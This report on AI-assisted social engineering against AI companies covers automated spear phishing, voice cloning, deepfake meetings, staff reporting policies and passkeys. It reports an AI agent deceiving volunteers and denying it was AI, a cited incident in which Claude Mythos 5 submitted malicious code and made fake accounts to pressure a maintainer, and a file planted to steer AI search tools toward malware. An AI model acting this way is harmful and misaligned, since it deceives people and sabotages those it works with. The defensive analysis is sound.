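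Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the automated emails could be roughly 35% to 71%. The experts also sent their whole group the same email about research projects, while the software researched each person. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI matches an expert who tailors every message. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a journal version, reports on the same 101 people, so its 2026 date doesn't mean it tested newer models.

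Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger and more realistic test, with 7,741 university employees. The university's phishing exercises are compulsory, so they did not ask for consent, but the staff council had approved the exercises and a briefing warned everyone a week before the first email. Their software searched the web for each email address and found public information for about half. Small open models, running on the researchers' own hardware, then wrote a profile and an email for each person.

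| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

(The study gives 10.0% for the AI-tailored emails, but that figure also counts emails that never arrived.)

Tailoring probably raises the click rate by less than Czybik and colleagues conclude when they say it almost triples the rate. Most people who received a generic email in their study had no public profile, while everyone who received a tailored one did. The study also sent generic emails to six small groups of people with profiles, and the click rates of these groups average 5.9%. The click rate for tailored emails was about three-quarters higher than that average.

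More information about a person did not produce a better lure. The third of recipients with the longest profiles clicked about 6% of the time, compared with more than 12% for the others. When given a lot of material, the models paraphrased it and drifted off the subject, so the emails contained fewer specific details. Many AI researchers have long public records, so this software would have worked poorly against them. Stronger models would probably do better. In a small side trial, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models.

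Personal details can make a lure more convincing, but they have to fit the recipient's work. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 consenting American workers to judge emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The participants knew the emails were fake phishing. The emails had four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a named coworker and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that a participant said they would click rose by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). But wrong or vague details, or a request that would normally come through another channel, made people suspicious.

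As the emails became more personal, participants who would not have clicked became less likely to say they would report them and more likely to say they would delete them. If people behave this way at work, a company would receive the fewest reports of the attacks that took the most preparation. However, these were survey answers, and people may act differently with real emails.

### What 500 tailored emails cost

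Suppose an attacker wants to send a tailored email to each of 500 AI researchers. Writing each one by hand takes seven minutes, as in the university trial, and the writer earns $35 an hour, about the average American wage. The automated emails cost $0.03 each, the attacker already has the software, and every email arrives. The click rates are the same as in the trial.

| | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
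| Working time | 58 hours | Almost none |
| Cost | About $2,040 | $15 |
| Expected clicks | 121 | 52 |
| Cost per click | About $17 | About $0.29 |

Automation makes each click nearly 60 times cheaper. The estimate of seven minutes per email may be too low for careful work, since Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write each one by hand. At that speed, the 500 emails would cost about $9,900.

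The assumption that the software already exists matters a lot. Heiding and colleagues estimated that building theirs would take 260 hours of an engineer's time, or about $16,000. Building it for this one campaign would cost an attacker more than writing the emails by hand. The attacker would have to send about 4,000 emails, at seven minutes each, to recover the cost. AI coding agents have probably made such software much cheaper to build since 2024.

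$2,000 is a trivial sum for a foreign intelligence service, which could always afford to write to 500 researchers individually. Even generic emails would probably have got some clicks from so many people. Automation makes more difference to criminals, who previously had to choose between sending a crude message to thousands of people or a tailored one to a few. An AI company should therefore expect more tailored lures from ordinary criminals, aimed at people who don't think they're important enough to target.

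### Long automated conversations

The lures above are single messages, but the attackers who deceived the maintainer of Axios spent about two weeks on him. Software can now do at least part of that work. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. The volunteers had agreed to a study of how people form relationships online, and were told only at the end that one partner was an AI agent, running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

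On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of volunteers, compared with 18% for the human partners, or about ten people compared with four. Volunteers also trusted the agent more and sent it most of their messages. The agent added typing mistakes and delays to its replies. When it forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted that.

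The comparison has several weaknesses. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters, and they recommended a different app. Volunteers had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. Once the volunteers learned that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mostly to hindsight. People might also notice more when they know to look, which would be encouraging for training, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

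The same researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-fraud operations, many of them victims of trafficking. They estimate that 87% of the workforce handles the early stages, finding targets and winning their trust, mostly from scripts. Senior staff take over to ask for money. An intelligence service could divide the work the same way. Software would keep up hundreds of friendly conversations with AI staff, and an officer would join only the promising ones. Nobody has documented this, but it would remove the main limit on fake recruiters and online honeypots, which is the time they take.

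One AI agent can also pose as several people. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a July test and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

### Cloned voices and automated calls

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a system that makes voice phishing (vishing) calls by itself. It called 240 consenting people who were playing employees of an invented company and had made-up information to protect. Of these, 52% gave away something sensitive, at a cost of between $0.50 and $1.16 per success.

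Of the participants who received no warning, 77% disclosed sensitive information, compared with 33% of those who received the strongest one. In the Dutch street survey, by contrast, a warning had no effect. But even the 33% is close to the best case for training, because participants in this study heard the warning as part of the instructions for their role and had no other work to distract them.

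In a newer and larger study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls instead of calling them live. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, and up to 36% did when the caller posed as a relative in distress. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed. Some AI voices were about as convincing as human ones, and Heiding and colleagues see the main danger in the low cost of automation, not in superhuman persuasion.

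Attackers don't need AI to succeed by phone. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) describes a campaign in the first half of 2025 in which callers persuaded employees to hand over login details and approve a malicious version of a legitimate application. It quotes a warning from the security company Mandiant that automated defences have a harder time stopping live attacks because a person steers the conversation.

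#### Can people recognise a fake voice or face?

Most people can't reliably recognise a cloned voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

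*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 people could tell AI voices from human ones in short clips from scam calls. They were right only 37.5% of the time. They listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, but the AI clips had these too. The study used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the exact figure is weak evidence about voices in general. The more useful finding is that people were often fairly confident when they were wrong.

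These listeners did not know the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the real voice well. An engineer might therefore detect a clone of the colleague at the next desk. The help-desk worker is less likely to detect one, because most of the employees who call her are strangers.

How well people detect fake faces depends on the material. *Is this real?* presents a new study and reviews earlier ones, in which people judged deepfake videos with 58% to 89% accuracy. For still images of faces, accuracy ranged from chance to about 65%, and people tended to overrate their ability. A profile photograph is therefore very weak evidence of identity.

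Training people to spot AI-generated faces helps a little. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* randomly assigned 184 people to a short lesson or no lesson. The trained group did 2.79 percentage points better overall, but became worse at recognising real faces as real. For a company whose staff spend their days on video calls with real colleagues, the gain is not worth that loss. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of earlier training as mixed. The lesson it tested taught people to look for rendering flaws, which newer image generators may no longer produce.

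#### The Arup video meeting

The best-known confirmed fraud by fake video meeting happened at Arup, a British engineering company. In early 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. He suspected phishing, but his doubts went away when he joined a video meeting where the chief financial officer and other colleagues looked and sounded right. He made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million ($25 million). Hong Kong police said everyone else in the meeting was fake.

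The employee had rightly suspected the message, but he dropped his suspicion after seeing the video. He discovered the fraud when he later checked with head office. Calling head office before the first transfer would have prevented it, provided he had found the number himself. The Axios attackers later used the same approach, with a cloned likeness of a founder.

### Which advice is out of date?

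| Older advice | Why it now fails |
|---|---|
| Look for spelling mistakes and an odd tone | Models write clean, friendly prose. Mistakes are still suspicious, but their absence means nothing |
| Trust people who know about your work | Software can find and insert such details for a few cents |
| Ask whether you are talking to a bot | When told to pose as a person, models from three companies denied being AI every time Gressel and colleagues asked |
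| Get them on video | Attackers can fake the face, the voice and the other people in the meeting |
| Relax once you have chatted for weeks | Software can chat for weeks with hundreds of people |

All of this advice asks the employee to judge whether the other person seems genuine. AI has made that judgement much less reliable, but the attacker still has to ask at some point for a login, an installation, an account change, a payment or an unpublished result. As with honeypots, the request itself should be the warning sign, however well the employee thinks she knows the person making it.

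A staff member can still verify a request through a channel she knew before the contact began, because a more convincing fake doesn't give the attacker control of that channel. If someone may have taken over a colleague's account, replying to that account is useless for verification, so she should call the colleague instead.

This rule is practical because it rarely applies. An engineer can't verify everyone who writes to her, but few people ask her to install something or to send unpublished results to a new address. The rule works badly against elicitation, where an attacker may only state an incorrect figure and wait for her to correct it. The argument for teaching people to watch for requests is that attackers can improve their fakes but still have to make a request. None of the trials above tested whether this works better than teaching people to spot fakes.

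BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the university trial, recommends that training include personalised attacks, so that staff learn that a message can be about them and still be fraudulent. This seems sensible, because an employee who has only seen generic tests may reasonably conclude that phishing is always generic.

### AI products as bait

Attackers also use the names of AI products as lures. In June 2026 Microsoft described several such campaigns, none of which involved a breach of the impersonated companies. From 20 to 22 April, emails impersonating Anthropic reached people at more than 2,000 organisations, over half of them in information technology. The attackers told recipients that their Claude accounts had broken the usage rules, and attached an appeal form. The form led to what was probably an adversary-in-the-middle attack on Microsoft logins. In another campaign, attackers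 sent as many as 100,000 emails in a day asking people to update their ChatGPT payment details.

A fake copy of DeepSeek V4 is more worrying for AI researchers. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed the model on 24 April 2026. Within hours, someone created a GitHub page with its logo, real benchmark results and two files that supposedly installed it. The files contained malware that steals passwords and other data. Microsoft saw the first victim download one about four hours later.

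Many AI researchers try a new model on the day it appears, and searching for DeepSeek V4 would have led them to the malware. Four days after the launch, the fake page was the top Bing result for one obvious query, above DeepSeek's official page. On Google, the fake page and two copies held three of the first four places. The attackers had also added a text file meant to make AI search tools recommend the page, so asking a chatbot where to download the model would not have been an independent check. DeepSeek had not published V4 on GitHub, and anyone who started from the company's website would have found the right place to download it.

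The same malware appeared under the names of GPT-5.5, Claude Code, Kimi and other products, so the attackers can be ready for the next launch. An AI company could reduce the risk by having one team download each new outside model, check it and put it on an internal server within hours. If that took a week, researchers would go back to searching for the model on their own.

### Can AI screen the messages?

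AI can also read incoming messages and flag suspicious ones. Heiding and colleagues' 2024 study tested this on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. Oddly, it caught every phishing email written by human experts but only 81% of ordinary phishing emails from public collections.

Eighteen legitimate emails are far too few to measure the false-alarm rate. The screen flagged none of them, but the true rate could still be as high as about 15%. Even a low rate matters because phishing is rare. If one email in 1,000 is phishing and the screen wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff will see about ten false alarms for every real attack, and may learn to ignore the warnings.

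Existing filters can do much worse against tailored emails. When Czybik and colleagues ran their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949. (For the trial itself, they had configured the filter to let the emails through.) Long conversations are even harder to filter because each message is harmless by itself. Three widely used moderation filters detected none of the romance-fraud chats that Gressel and colleagues tested.

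How well an AI screen works also depends on how a company sets it up. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested AI agents that handle email on their own and found that, with the worst standing instructions, they missed more than 97% of phishing emails. The researchers had deliberately searched for bad instructions, so a typical company should do better. But an agent that can open links or reply on an employee's behalf is another target for attackers, and a company should test it with tailored lures before giving it access to a real mailbox.

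AI screening is most useful as a second opinion when someone is deciding whether to trust a message. In the 15-month study, warnings on emails worked far better than training, and an AI screen could write warnings that state the specific problem, for example that a supposed co-author has never used this address before. Like any mail filter, it can't help when the attacker reaches someone on a private phone or through an app the company doesn't monitor.

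## How can a company get its staff to report suspicious contacts?

A company gets more reports if reporting takes a minute, someone answers quickly, and nobody gets into trouble for an honest mistake. Even then, most people who receive a suspicious message probably won't report it. In the largest study of reporting inside a single company, the most active group of employees reported 22% of the test emails they received.

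### What a report achieves

Suppose an engineer tells the security team that someone claiming to be a research partner has emailed her a link to a login page. The team can remove the same email from other inboxes, block the page and warn the other recipients. It can find out who has already typed in a password, end their sessions and lock their accounts. Verizon's yearly study of security breaches, the *2025 DBIR* (2025), recommends automating as much of this work as possible.

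The security team can't block anything based on a report of a conversation, but it can link the report to others. That may be the only way to notice bracketing questions spread across several engineers. Early reports matter because these approaches take time. According to the *DBIR* (2026), about 25% of espionage-motivated incidents involve social engineering, in which attackers build rapport with their targets over a long period.

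### Who has a legal duty to report?

In the United States, the duty to report falls on people with security clearances and the companies that employ them. Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), in force since June 2017, covers people who have access to classified information and people in "sensitive" jobs, who could seriously harm national security even without such access. A rule in the Federal Register (2020) applied the directive to all cleared employees of government contractors. The contractors' own duties are in section 117.8 of title 32 of the federal regulations, eCFR's *Reporting requirements*.

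| What must be reported | Who reports it | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service | The cleared employee | The agency behind the clearance, normally through the contractor's security officer |
| A continuing close relationship with a foreign national | The cleared employee | The same |
| Attempted elicitation, blackmail or enticement to obtain classified or other legally protected information | The cleared employee | The same |
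| Any attempt to elicit information from a cleared employee, or a sign that foreign intelligence is targeting one | The contractor | The agency that oversees the contractor's security |
| Possible espionage or sabotage at the contractor's premises | The contractor | The nearest FBI field office, in writing, with a copy to the oversight agency |

Employees must report these contacts as soon as possible, and those who don't may lose their clearance. SEAD 3 exempts limited or casual public contact, so a cleared engineer doesn't have to report every foreign researcher who stops at her conference poster, but she must report any with whom she exchanges personal information.

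SEAD 3's elicitation clause may not cover an unpublished training method, because it applies only to classified information and other information that the law specifically forbids people to disclose. The contractor's reporting duty is wider and covers attempts by anyone, of any nationality, to elicit "information" of any kind from a cleared employee. A cleared engineer should therefore tell her security officer about the stranger who asked about training data, even if she isn't sure that SEAD 3 requires it.

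These rules cover AI staff who work on classified government projects and some who protect the company. For example, Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) reports that OpenAI requires a clearance for its senior global security investigator. A researcher who has no clearance and works only on commercial models has no duty under either rule, however valuable her knowledge is.

### What can a company ask of everyone else?

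A company can put a reporting duty in its employment contracts or security policy. A leaflet from DCSA (2021) is a better model than SEAD 3, because much of it describes requests that an employee can easily recognise. It tells contractors' staff to report people who ask for information outside the scope of a contract, ask about coworkers or job duties, or want them to break company rules. An AI company could add requests to install software, reveal unpublished results or take paid calls about the employee's field.

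The company should not copy the whole of SEAD 3. People with the highest clearances must report marriages, foreign property and large inheritances, and they accept this in return for access to government secrets. A private employer that demanded the same would collect a lot of personal information that reveals very little about attackers. The company should also get legal advice on its reporting rules, particularly in California, where the constitutional right to privacy applies to private employers too.

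SEAD 3 also requires many people with security clearances to report journalists who seek classified information. If an AI company applied the same rule to its own secrets, it could find out which employees were talking to reporters about safety. A fair policy would exempt contacts with journalists, regulators, lawyers and union representatives, unless the employee suspects an impostor.

### How many people report?

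In the 15-month study by Lain and colleagues, about 21,000 employees had a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages. Among participants in the phishing experiment, office and IT staff who used computers all day reported 22% of the simulated emails, compared with 10.2% for staff who rarely used a computer and 7.6% for shop staff who mostly used one specialised program. Reports arrived at a steady rate throughout the study, so people did not seem to tire of reporting.

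About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, the company would get 8 to 25 reports, very probably including one in the first five minutes. The estimate for the first five minutes is somewhat optimistic, because if each report has a 10% chance of arriving that soon, the chance of at least one is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with eight.

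Training probably explains only part of the fourfold difference in reporting rates in Verizon's *2025 DBIR*. Employees trained within the past 30 days reported about 21% of simulated phishing emails, against a base rate of 5%. The data come from more than 7,000 organisations, but Verizon did not analyse whether the training caused the difference. Organisations that train often may also have better reporting tools and answer reports faster. The trial at the financial technology firm had an untrained control group, and the gap there was only one percentage point.

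#### Why people stay silent

Earlier research cited by Lain and colleagues found that employees held back from reporting because they could not see what the IT department did with their reports, or because it answered slowly. Their own results suggest that feedback helps, since employees who learned they had caught a phishing email went on to report more than those who heard back only about false alarms. But this comparison slightly overstates the benefit of feedback, because the second group included everyone who had reported only harmless emails, even those whom the company would have told if they had caught a phishing email.

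Employees may also stop warning a company that seems not to listen. Reuters reported, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the hidden recorder after years of internal warnings about security.

Fear is another likely reason staff don't report suspicious contacts. Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after leak investigations, and AI companies are hiring more investigators. Ma counts 33 counterintelligence hires at Anthropic so far in 2026, up from nine in 2024. These specialists can make good use of a report, but if they also investigate employees, an engineer may worry that reporting a nosy stranger will lead to questions about what she told him. A company can reduce this worry by having reports go to people who don't investigate employees.

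### Why do narrow campaigns escape?

As with failures, the chance that at least one of *n* independent targets reports is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, where *r* is the reporting rate. One report is usually enough for a phishing email, because the security team can examine the message. A vague conversation may not seem significant until a second person reports a similar one. The chance of at least two reports is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n* − *nr*(1 − *r*)^(*n*−1).

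| Number of targets | At least one report, *r* = 10% | At least one report, *r* = 20% | At least two reports, *r* = 10% | At least two reports, *r* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% | 26% | 62% |
| 50 | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

If an attacker contacts fifty employees, the company will almost certainly hear about it, even if the reporting rate is low. With ten targets, doubling the reporting rate from 10% to 20% raises the chance of at least one report from 65% to 89% and more than doubles the chance of at least two. With three targets, the security team will probably receive too few reports to link the approaches at either rate.

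The actual chance that someone reports a narrowly targeted campaign is probably lower, because respondents in Francia and colleagues' survey were less inclined to report the most personal emails.

Attackers can also spread a few targets across several organisations, as TA419 did. Suppose two policy experts work at each of four organisations, and each expert has a 20% chance of reporting. Each organisation has a 36% chance of hearing about the campaign from its own staff. If the four share reports, the chance that they all hear about it rises to 83%. AI companies compete for the same researchers, but they lose little by warning one another about fake recruiters.

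### What if the employee has something to hide?

An engineer who ran a fake coding test while looking for another job may need to report it within minutes. The company should promise that neither her manager nor the recruiting team will learn about the job search from her report. Security staff need to know which file she ran and which accounts were open on the computer she used, but not why she wanted to leave.

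An employee who is having an affair may be even more reluctant to report a suspicious contact. If the new partner asks for unpublished results, the employee should be able to report the request without describing the relationship, unless the partner is a supplier or customer, which makes the relationship itself a conflict of interest. If someone is blackmailing the employee, the company should offer a lawyer and help contacting the police. It should not promise that the affair will stay secret, since a prosecution could make it public.

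Blackmailers can use other secrets too. The *DBIR* cites NetClean research on almost 270,000 work computers, in which about one employee in 500 had used a work device to open extremist, exploitative or similarly compromising material. Some of that material is illegal, and no company should offer to overlook it. But an employee being blackmailed over something lawful needs to know he will keep his job if he reports the threat.

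People who have already fallen for a lure rarely report it. In the 15-month study, 6% of those who did something dangerous and saw no training page afterwards reported the email immediately. The others may have been ashamed, but many probably never realised that anything was wrong, and there is no way to tell from the study how many belong to each group. Of those who did report, 96.3% also ticked a box to admit that they had opened the link or attachment.

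### Mandatory reporting, amnesty or a confidential contact?

Mandatory reporting makes an awkward decision easier. An engineer who feels silly reporting a pleasant stranger, or disloyal reporting a friend, can tell herself that she has no choice. A rule also lets the company act against someone who concealed an approach. But the rule discourages late reports, because an employee who has kept quiet for a month must admit to breaking it as well as to the original mistake.

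Amnesty solves that problem by promising not to punish people for honest mistakes that they report themselves. American aviation has long done this. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection excludes crimes and accidents. Amnesty is unlikely to make people careless, since few employees would hand over a password because they expected forgiveness. An AI company's amnesty should exclude deliberate leaks but cover late reports, perhaps with a weaker promise, because a late report is much better than none.

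An employer can't promise full amnesty where classified information is involved. US federal regulations (eCFR) require contractors to keep a graduated scale of penalties for violations and negligence, and to tell the government what action they took. Their reports must say whether the employee deliberately disregarded the rules, was negligent or showed a pattern of poor judgement. A company that does both classified and unclassified work should explain this limit before anyone relies on the amnesty.

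An employee who receives a suspicious approach can discuss it with a confidential contact, someone outside their management chain, before deciding whether to make a formal report. This suits people who have something to hide or aren't sure that anything happened. But it can delay the company's response, because the contact may hear about a stolen login and be unable to act on it. The contact should therefore say at the start which matters they must pass on, such as an active intrusion, a threat to someone's safety or anything the law requires the company to report.

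A company can combine mandatory reporting for a short list of requests, amnesty for honest mistakes and a confidential contact for everything else. No study appears to compare these arrangements. If a company adopts only one, amnesty is probably the best choice, because it brings in reports from people who have already given something away.

### The report form and the reply

SEAD 3 lists the details that cleared staff must give about attempted elicitation, and most of them suit an AI company. A form could ask:

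| Question | What the security team does with the answer |
|---|---|
| Did you enter a password, run a file, or share anything? (Yes / No / Not sure) | Handles "yes" and "not sure" first |
| When did it happen, and how did they contact you? | Searches the right records |
| What name, employer, address or phone number did they give? | Looks for the same details in other reports |
| What did they want to know, or want you to do? | Links approaches made under different names |
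| Is the contact still going on? | Advises the employee how to respond |
| Is there anyone who should not see this report? | Keeps it from a manager or a colleague |

Only the fourth question should be compulsory. The form should not ask for the other person's nationality or why the employee was talking to them. Anyone who answers "yes" to the first question should immediately see a phone number, because an attacker could use a stolen session before anyone reads the form. The team should also check the computer's records, since in 13% of the reports of simulated emails in the 15-month study, employees wrongly said they had opened the link or attachment.

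The employee should get an automatic reply within seconds:

> Thank you for your report. Leila Brandt will read it within the hour. Please keep the messages and don't answer them for now. If you entered a password or ran a file, call 5500 immediately. You won't be disciplined for an honest mistake, and your manager can't see this report. By noon tomorrow, we'll tell you what we found, even if the contact was harmless.

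The company should send this message only if it can keep every promise in it. The follow-up matters more than the thanks because it shows the employee that someone acted on the report.

### Handling false alarms

Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of reports at 68%, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. That figure appears to include the company's own simulated emails, which made up about 60% of the reports. Of the 7,191 other emails that employees reported, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, so only about 18% were dangerous.

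The false alarms took little work to handle because software sorted most of them. People had to decide only 689 cases in 15 months, or about one and a half a day, and they overruled the software in 50 of these. In the last five months, the company traced employees' reports to 252 real phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

Reports about conversations take more work to handle, because a person has to read each one and perhaps call the employee. They can also harm outsiders. A student who asked clumsy questions at a party might be turned down for a job at the company a year later because a recruiter found his name in a security file. The company should keep these records from hiring staff and delete names after a fixed period if nothing links them to another report.

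### Reports about colleagues and foreign friends

SEAD 3 requires people with security clearances to report one another for heavy debts, alcohol abuse, some apparent mental health problems and any activity that raises doubts about whether a colleague should keep their clearance. A company that applied this rule to all its staff would give them an easy way to hurt a rival or a former partner. People with debts or depression would also have a reason to avoid asking for help.

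The contractor rule bars companies from reporting adverse information about an employee on the basis of "rumor or innuendo". An AI company should likewise accept a report about a colleague only if it describes something the person did, such as copying files to a private drive. Someone outside the team should review the report, and the colleague should normally get a chance to explain before losing any access. Contractors have some protection from defamation claims when they make reports the government requires, but a company that voluntarily passes on gossip shouldn't count on the same protection.

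SEAD 3's rule on reporting close foreign friends would make little sense in a typical AI laboratory. A team of six Americans and four foreign nationals has 24 possible friendships between the two groups, and if the rule applied to everyone, the Americans would have to report each one that became close. The security team would end up with a list of ordinary friendships between colleagues, and the foreign researchers, whose reports it may need most, would learn that their employer keeps it.

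## How far can phishing-resistant sign-in replace vigilance?

Phishing-resistant sign-in can almost completely replace vigilance against fake login pages, but it does little against an attacker who persuades an employee to run a program, approve an app or answer a question.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* defines phishing resistance as keeping sign-in secrets from an impostor site "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person signing in). Training can't provide this protection, because it works only by making people more vigilant.

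### How a fake page defeats passwords, codes and push approvals

Nadia Ferris, a hypothetical engineer, normally signs in to her company's systems at login.halden.example. She gets a message warning that her training run will stop unless she signs in again. The link goes to halden-login.example, where an attacker has set up an adversary-in-the-middle page. TA419 used this kind of page, and one was probably behind the fake Claude appeal forms.

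1. Nadia opens the page, which looks right because it copies the real one.
2. She types her password. The attacker's server passes it to the real site, which accepts it and asks for a second proof of identity.
3. The real site texts her a code. She types it into the fake page, and the attacker's server passes it on before it expires.
4. The real site sends back a session token, and the attacker's server keeps it.

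A code from an authenticator app fails in the same way. It shows that somebody has Nadia's phone, but not which website she is looking at. NIST therefore doesn't count any code that people type by hand as phishing-resistant.

With a push approval, the real site sends a prompt to Nadia's phone in step 3, and she taps "yes" because she is trying to sign in. Some apps also make her enter a number from the login page, but the fake page can show the same number. Entering a number helps against a different attack, in which someone who already has her password sends repeated prompts until she approves one to make them stop. Because of that attack, NIST no longer accepts prompts that only ask the user to compare two numbers and approve.

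### Why a passkey or security key is different

A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on a phone or laptop. A hardware security key is a small separate device that does the same job. Suppose Nadia's company had given her one.

When she registers it, the device creates a private key and a matching public key for login.halden.example. The private key stays on the device, and the company's site stores the public key. The public key can check a signature but can't produce one, so a thief who copied the site's public keys couldn't use them to log in.

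When she signs in, the site sends a challenge, a long random number that it uses only once. Her browser adds the address of the page she is on. Nadia unlocks the device with a PIN or fingerprint, and the device signs the challenge and the address together. In simplified form, the signature is

*s* = Sign(*k*, *c*, *a*)

where *k* is the private key, *c* the challenge and *a* the address. The site accepts *s* only if *c* is the challenge it has just sent and *a* is its own address.

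On Monday's fake page, the attacker's server can still fetch a genuine challenge, *c*, and pass it to Nadia. But the page's address is halden-login.example, so her browser blocks any request for a signature for the real address. If the page requests a signature for its own address, her device has no key to use. Even if a faulty browser let the signature through, it would contain the wrong address, *a*, and the real site would reject it. The attacker therefore can't log in this way even if Nadia believes the message.

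*An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) tests the phishing resistance of passkeys with two attacks. One used a corrupted device that created keys the attacker already knew. The other changed the list of authorities that the victim's browser trusts to vouch for websites, so that a fake site could pass as the real address. Both required the attacker to tamper with the victim's equipment first, and the paper concludes that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true".

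The attack on the browser exploits a weakness that NIST acknowledges. Passkeys rely on the site's name, so they can fail if an impostor gets a certificate for that name. The smart cards that US government staff use avoid this by tying the signature to the encrypted connection. For most companies the difference hardly matters, because an attacker who can change which certificate authorities the browser trusts can probably steal the session anyway.

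### The evidence from companies

The best-known results are several years old. In July 2018, Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that its more than 85,000 employees had had no reported or confirmed account takeovers since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. No training trial has come close to this, though Google was reporting on itself and could count only the takeovers it knew about.

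On 20 July 2022, attackers sent phishing texts to at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, within a minute. Some went to personal phones, and the attackers also texted employees' relatives. The texts linked to a copy of Cloudflare's login page, at an address the attackers had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. Three employees entered their passwords, according to Cloudflare (2022). The page was also built to collect one-time codes and pass them on immediately, but Cloudflare's staff used hardware keys instead. The attackers tried to log in with the stolen passwords, but Cloudflare's records show that the key requirement blocked them.

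The failure rate was at most about 4%, lower than in most of the training trials, yet the attackers still got three working passwords. Around the same time, a very similar attack breached Twilio, a communications company. Cloudflare's account doesn't explain how Twilio's staff signed in, so comparing the two companies provides weaker evidence than the failed logins at Cloudflare, which show what the attackers did with correct passwords and why it didn't work.

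Vigilance still helped. Employees began reporting the messages within about a minute, and within ten minutes the security team had blocked the fake site on company devices and warned all staff. The page was also set up to download remote-control software for anyone who got past the login, but nobody at Cloudflare did. A security key would not have stopped the download, though Cloudflare says other software on its laptops would have.

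#### Newer figures

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (July 2026) reported that phishing-resistant sign-in protected 99.97% of the company's combinations of user and device. That coverage is impressive, but it doesn't show how many accounts attackers took over.

Multifactor sign-in can block over 99% of attacks on accounts, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). But Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* reports that more than 97% of these attacks guess passwords. A second factor that stopped every guess but only two-thirds of the other attacks would still block 99% overall (97 + 2). The 99% figure is therefore a good reason to use any second factor, but almost no evidence of how well one stops fake login pages.

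Attackers still use those pages. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a campaign that targeted more than 35,000 people at over 13,000 organisations between 14 and 16 April 2026. The emails claimed that the recipient's employer had opened a conduct case against them, and eventually led to an adversary-in-the-middle login page. Microsoft doesn't report how many people lost their accounts. There seems to be no newer equivalent of Google's figure and no randomised trial of security keys, so the case for the keys rests mainly on how they work, supported by a few companies' experience.

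### What the NIST guideline requires

NIST's current guideline on digital identity, SP 800-63-4, dates from July 2025. The volume on signing in, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), sets three levels of assurance:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum sign-in | One factor, such as a password | Two factors | Two factors, including a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off the device |
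| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Not required | Must be available | Required |
| Recommended longest session | 30 days | 24 hours, or 1 hour without activity | 12 hours, or 15 minutes without activity |

Federal agencies must go further than the middle column and require phishing-resistant sign-in from all staff, contractors and partners who use federal systems. An AI company doesn't have to follow the guideline for its own systems, but the guideline is a sensible model.

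Level 3 rules out synced passkeys, which a cloud service copies to all of a user's devices. Syncing is convenient when someone buys a new phone, but it makes the passkey only as safe as the cloud account. A company could allow synced passkeys for most staff and require hardware keys for people who sign software, manage accounts or can reach the model weights.

The guideline also bans voice recognition as a way of proving identity, which makes sense given how convincing cloned voices have become.

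### What a security key leaves open

In its annual report on digital threats, Microsoft (2026) counts passkeys and other phishing-resistant sign-in methods among the best safeguards, but also says that attackers heavily exploit people to get in. Both can be true because attackers have many ways to avoid the login page.

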